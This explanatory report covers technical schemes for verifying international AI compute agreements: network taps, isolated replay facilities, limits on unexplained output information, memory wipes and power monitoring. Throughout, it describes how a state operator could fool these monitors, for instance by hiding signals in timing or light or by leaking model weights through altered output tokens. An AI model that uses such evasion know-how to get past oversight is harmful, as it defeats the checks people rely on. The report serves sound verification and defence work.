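The same problem would probably affect proofs of post-training, where developers often use people's ratings of a model's answers. A developer could prove that it trained on a certain set of ratings, but not that real people gave them. If the raters signed each rating as they made it, the developer could prove that too. It would have to arrange the signing before the rating began, because a signature added afterwards shows only that somebody was willing to sign.

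## Network taps and later challenges: checking a rival state's data centre

Two rival states may not want to wait for zero-knowledge proofs of training. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute outlines a system they could build sooner, mostly from equipment already on sale. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the data centre's operator is a government working with all its companies to break an agreement secretly, and the verifier is a rival government that would like to steal the operator's models, code and data while checking them.

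Such an agreement might require states to register their models, run only approved ones, and prevent their use for forbidden purposes such as fraud. A data centre's total computing power would not show whether it had followed these rules. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every pass through a model. The hardest breach to catch is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, and a system that can catch this should also catch unapproved models and secret training.

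### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a contract. The request travels along an optical fibre to a group of a few hundred AI chips. This fibre is the only connection the operator is allowed between the chips and the outside world, and a network tap copies everything on it. The tap receives one long stream of bytes that mixes this request with other users' requests and with file transfers. It hashes the stream in chunks, without separating the requests and transfers, and sends out the hashes.

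The operator needs to know that the tap sends out nothing except hashes. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of the tap's signal, which the operator compares with hashes of its own copy of the traffic. A malicious tap could still hide a message in the timing of its signals or in slight changes to the light. The hashes therefore pass through the operator's gateway, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends the hashes on in batches or at random times. The gateway could alter the hashes, so another splitter returns the gateway's output to the verifier's device for comparison. The last digits of timestamps could also hide a message, so the tap adds no timestamps and each side records when the hashes arrive.

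The operator keeps the traffic and writes an index, or manifest, that states which hashes cover which requests and files.

Months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must then supply the matching records to an isolated facility inside its own data centre. This contains at least three small computer clusters, one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster does the same work:

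1. It hashes the records and compares the results with the hashes the verifier picked.
2. It pieces together the request and the answer, and checks them against the manifest.
3. It runs the declared model on the request and compares the result with the recorded answer.
4. It checks whether the work was training or inference, whether the model was on the approved list, and whether the answer suggests a forbidden use.

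The clusters then compare results, and the facility releases nothing unless they agree. If they find no problem, the facility releases only the hashes it checked, so the verifier never reads the contract. If they find a breach, the facility can identify the hashes of the suspicious records.

An operator that cannot produce a matching record fails the check immediately. If the rerun gives a different answer, or the clusters disagree, the two sides have to investigate. A dishonest verifier could exploit this by deliberately making its cluster fail whenever a model used a certain technique, revealing one yes-or-no fact about the model each time. Cankaya therefore proposes that the states agree in advance on how many such failures to tolerate.

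### Recording first and judging later

The taps have to keep up with all the traffic, and they sit inside a building that holds many secrets. Cankaya wants them to be fixed circuits with no software, which leaves an attacker very little to exploit. The isolated facility needs complicated software, including AI agents that read answers and judge what they were for, but it handles only a small sample and can work slowly.

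Separating the taps from the later checks also lets the verifier re-examine old records with better software, so a cheat would have to fool programs that nobody has written yet. The states could change their rules without replacing the taps.

Storage may be a problem. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day. If each request and its answer took up 8 kilobytes, a year's worth would fill about 50 petabytes, which is large but manageable. However, his cost estimate for the taps allows for total traffic up to about 100 times larger, which would fill 5,000 petabytes, or about 20 times the capacity of the storage system Meta used for Llama 3. Much of that traffic would be the same files sent repeatedly, so the operator could keep one copy of each and recreate the traffic when challenged. The recreated traffic would have to match the original bit for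 bit, but ordinary networking software does not always divide a file into the same packets. Cankaya refers to unpublished research that solves this.

### Avoiding a chip that both sides must trust

The design does not require one state to trust another's chip. Besides the problems with sealed chips described earlier, Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its transistors. The change adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to see, even with an electron microscope.

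Both sides only need to inspect the parts that contain no digital logic, such as the splitters, the one-way optical links and the enclosures. The simplest kind of splitter is two fibres with their glass cores fused together, and an inspector can examine the join under a microscope.

In the attestation schemes, using clusters from several makers was a problem because a single compromised enclave could leak the model. Cankaya's facility reduces this risk by comparing the clusters' outputs before releasing them, so one compromised cluster cannot send anything out by itself. This works only if the clusters do not share a weakness, so they need different suppliers, hardware and software.

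Replaying a large model also requires fast AI chips, which are far too complex for either side to verify as trustworthy. Each cluster therefore has a simple, secure device that sends the AI chips the recorded request but not the recorded answer. A compromised chip has no access to the answer that would pass, so it has to do the calculation.

All this still depends on guards. They would watch the cables, the outer perimeter, who enters and what they touch, while sensors monitored for suspicious radio signals and sound. Inspectors would check the splitters and other parts at random, and take some to a laboratory if necessary. Seals would help, as at Rokkasho, but Cankaya does not expect them alone to stop a capable state.

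The operator might try to send data past the tap by radio or along the power lines. Blocking every such signal is impractical, so the aim is to keep them below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending out 810 gigabytes of weights would take about 205 years. The isolated facility needs much stricter protection because it could leak the operator's secrets to the verifier, and even a few bits could matter. Stricter protection is more practical there because the facility may fill only three racks.

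### What it costs, and why training is harder

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The replays should be a small part of that cost. If the facility checks 3,000 of the fleet's requests a day and finds nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of requests broke the rules. Even if each check took as long as zkLLM's 803-second proof for a model with 13 billion weights, 28 of the 200,000 chips could do the work. The taps, storage, enclosures and guards will probably cost far more.

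These figures are for inference. In training, a boundary around a few hundred chips would cut through the busiest links. The verifier could instead draw the boundary around the whole training cluster, or tap the internal links and record random samples of the light. It is still uncertain whether a splitter can divide such fast signals without disrupting them, and the engineering company Amodo Design is working on this problem. Until it is resolved, the design is better suited to checking how states use their models than how they train them.

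### A rival that cannot afford to be caught

At 17 billion requests a day, the 0.1% limit is 17 million requests, and a state could do a lot of forbidden work with that many.

Cankaya replies with an idea from cryptography, the "covert adversary", which cheats only if it expects not to be caught. An ordinary hacker can fail many times and keep trying, but a state that wants to keep the benefits of an agreement risks losing them if it is caught even once. As with the EU's fines, cheating is not worthwhile if the expected penalty exceeds the gain.

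Suppose a state secretly sends 1,700 forbidden requests a day, or one in every ten million requests. It expects to gain $10 billion over two years, while exposure would cost it $100 billion because its rivals would leave the agreement. At 3,000 checks a day, the facility has about a 0.9% chance of opening a forbidden request in any month. Over two years the chance rises to 19%, which makes the expected cost $19 billion. This is more than the $10 billion gain, so the state should not cheat, even though it would probably not be caught.

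The result depends heavily on the two dollar figures. A government that expected a decisive military advantage might value it at more than $100 billion, in which case even certain detection would not deter it. The calculation also assumes that every check has the same independent chance of success, but a state could build a copy of the system and practise in private until it found a method that worked every time. Cankaya acknowledges this, but points out that the method would have to defeat every layer of protection at once, on every attempt.

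### A fault or a violation?

A failed check alone does not show whether the operator cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or the screening software misread an innocent answer.

Suppose the facility wrongly flags one honest record in 100,000. At 3,000 checks a day, that is about 11 false alarms a year. A true alarm would catch the state in the example about once every nine years. Even if the verifier knew that the state was cheating, any given alarm would have only a 1% chance of being real.

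This weakens the deterrent, because a state loses little from an alarm that it can plausibly blame on a fault. If investigators could prove deliberate cheating in only one in five true cases, the chance of exposure over two years would fall from 19% to about 4%. The expected cost of cheating would be $4 billion, so cheating would pay again. But if the verifier treats every alarm as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

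He recommends testing the system thoroughly to learn which faults are common. He also recommends agreeing on a series of steps, each revealing more, that always ends by deciding whether error or malice caused the alarm. He leaves the details of these steps for later. One sensible step would be to open more records from the same machine and hour, since a flipped bit should spoil very few of them, while a secret job would probably affect many.

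A commenter on Naci Cankaya's LessWrong post doubts that procedures can solve this, because the rate of false alarms limits what any investigation can prove, whoever runs it. The commenter cannot see what anyone could build to fix that.

More exact replays would at least remove rounding as an excuse for mismatches. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce a GPU's rounding. The operator has to record the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these changes while the model is running. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on a model with 4 billion weights, using software not yet optimised for speed. The method does not help when screening software misjudges what an answer was for.

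### Limiting what nobody can explain

Another design measures how much information could be hidden in the outputs. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also proposes isolating the chips, recording commitments to their traffic and later challenging the operator about a chosen output. The operator must then show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for the results of secret work.

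Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, study thieves who try to send a model's weights out through its answers. They point out that a model given the same input and random seed produces nearly the same answer every time, so a verifier that knows the seed can predict almost every token.

Suppose an operator can change a share *e* of the tokens without failing the check, and the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of *V*. Each token can then carry at most

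−*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) + *e* log₂(*V* − 1)

bits of hidden information. The first two terms measure what the operator can convey by choosing which tokens to change, and the last measures what it can convey by choosing the replacements. Rinberg and colleagues put the output of inference servers at around a terabyte of tokens a day. At four bytes per token and with a vocabulary of 100,000, this gives the following limits:

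| Share of tokens the operator can change | Hidden bits per token | Hidden data per day | Time to send 810 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them (no check) | 16.6 | 519 GB | 1.6 days |
| 1% | 0.25 | 7.7 GB | 105 days |
| 0.01% | 0.0031 | 98 MB | 23 years |

Current prototypes leave roughly 1% of the traffic unexplained, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay. For a rack of chips with an output limit of 100 kilobytes per second, that 1% amounts to 1 kilobyte per second available for secret work. The essay argues that recomputing outputs would slow secret training substantially only if the unexplained share fell below 0.01%.

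An occasional fault matters less in this design, because it adds only slightly to the unexplained total and nobody has to prove what caused it. But a limit on unexplained information cannot by itself stop an approved model from doing forbidden work. If the model helps to plan a fraud, the permitted computation predicts its answer perfectly, so the answer adds nothing to the unexplained total. To catch this misuse, something has to read the answer, as in Cankaya's facility.

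### What exists so far

Nobody has built either system in full. The table gives the state of the main parts, mostly as Cankaya describes them.

| Part | What exists |
|---|---|
| Network taps | Common commercial products. The Frankfurt stock exchange's system uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic. Cankaya knows of no product that hashes traffic at full speed in fixed circuits. |
| Device that removes hidden signals from network traffic | A university prototype on a programmable switch, but no version in fixed circuits |
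| Exact replay | A demonstration on one small model |
| Isolated facility | A precedent in arms control, where a system called CIVET analyses radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passed |
| AI agents that judge the records | A demonstration that distinguished training from inference using power, memory and temperature readings |
| Protection against radio and power-line leaks | Methods from other fields, but nothing cheap enough to install on a large scale |

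In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a gateway that combines the taps with a way to remove hidden signals. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Building one would be a cheap way to test whether the central part of the design works.

A secret job might slowly build up results in the chips' memory, so as a supporting method the verifier could periodically make the operator erase everything and prove it. Amodo Design has tried this in practice, and samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes the results.

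The operator has to fill the memory with numbers generated from a seed that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows a millisecond for each reply. The processor in the test could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, so the engineers used only numbers that take at least 65,536 hashes to recompute. An operator that had kept something else in memory could not recompute the missing numbers in time.

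On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the program overwrote more than 1,900 of about 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. The engineers then measured its speed on a server with Nvidia's H200 chips and estimated that it would take 43 minutes on one unit of the newer GB200 system, not counting the disks. Disks are much slower, and filling a one-terabyte disk took about 95 minutes, so the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. samdorey corrected the published timings after finding that the original calculation left out part of the security requirement.

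The online essay calls for wiping more than 99.99% of memory every few minutes, so even 43 minutes is too slow. Keeping disks out of the machines that run the models would help, and Amodo Design plans to look into this. The essay originally described verification at short notice as an open question. Its author later added that this seemed feasible and that prototypes of some of the methods would probably exist within months.

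### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues include network taps in a scheme of six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own. One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use devices separate from the chips, one relying on network taps and the other on sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

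Both designs above belong mainly to the network-tap layer. Power sensors could support them by showing whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity a data centre uses. Grok 4's training used about 1.26 kilowatts per chip, by Epoch AI's estimates. At that rate, if a verifier could account for a 100-megawatt data centre's power only to within 5%, the gap could hide about 4,000 chips. By Shavit's figures, that many chips running at full speed could finish a run of nearly 10²⁵ operations in a month. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, 2026) derives a formula for the most computation a given power record could conceal. It notes that power readings are known to reveal what honest operators run, but that how well they limit an operator trying to hide something is still an open question.

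Several weak layers can add up to a strong one. Three independent layers that each had a 30% chance of catching a violation would together have a 66% chance. The layers that rely on people are not fully independent, since a small and loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could "eventually" verify compliance, and they found a plausible answer to every technical challenge they identified. But they expect states will be able to get around the chip and device layers until research makes substantial progress. States could start using the layers that rely on people much sooner, though nobody knows how well those layers would work.

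Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, and elsewhere say "within a few years". Like Cankaya's, their plan puts simple verification devices in data centres and uses a separate place for confidential checks. Cankaya wants states to be able to install his system in weeks or months, but that assumes a finished and tested design. The five-year estimate is easier to believe, given how many parts exist only on paper.

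### Data centres that nobody has declared

A tap can record traffic only in a building where the operator has allowed someone to install it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an earlier version of the paper on the gateway, excludes undeclared computing from its scope.

Even a small undeclared share of a country's AI chips could matter. Intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military assets, such as tanks and warheads, had a median error of about 15%, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*. The essay argues that AI chips would probably be easier to count, but that probably no one could be sure China had not diverted 5% of its chips. If a country had 10 million chips, 5% would be 500,000, enough each year for about 18 training runs the size of Grok 4's.

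Such chips need not be in one place. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors could not look only for very large buildings. Declared sites could also send data to hidden ones. Another commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether the design would therefore have to forbid training across several data centres, and suggested that if every declared site had taps, the verifier could instead require the hashes of data leaving one site to match the hashes of data arriving at another.

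States would have to rely on other evidence to find the hidden sites themselves. Tracking chips from the factory, as Shavit proposed, would show how many are missing, but not where they went. Satellite images and public records may reveal new buildings and power supplies. Baker and colleagues also expect whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies to help. A state can collect intelligence without its rival's cooperation, but other countries find such evidence hard to check. A government that discovered a secret data centre might have to choose between proving its case and protecting its source.
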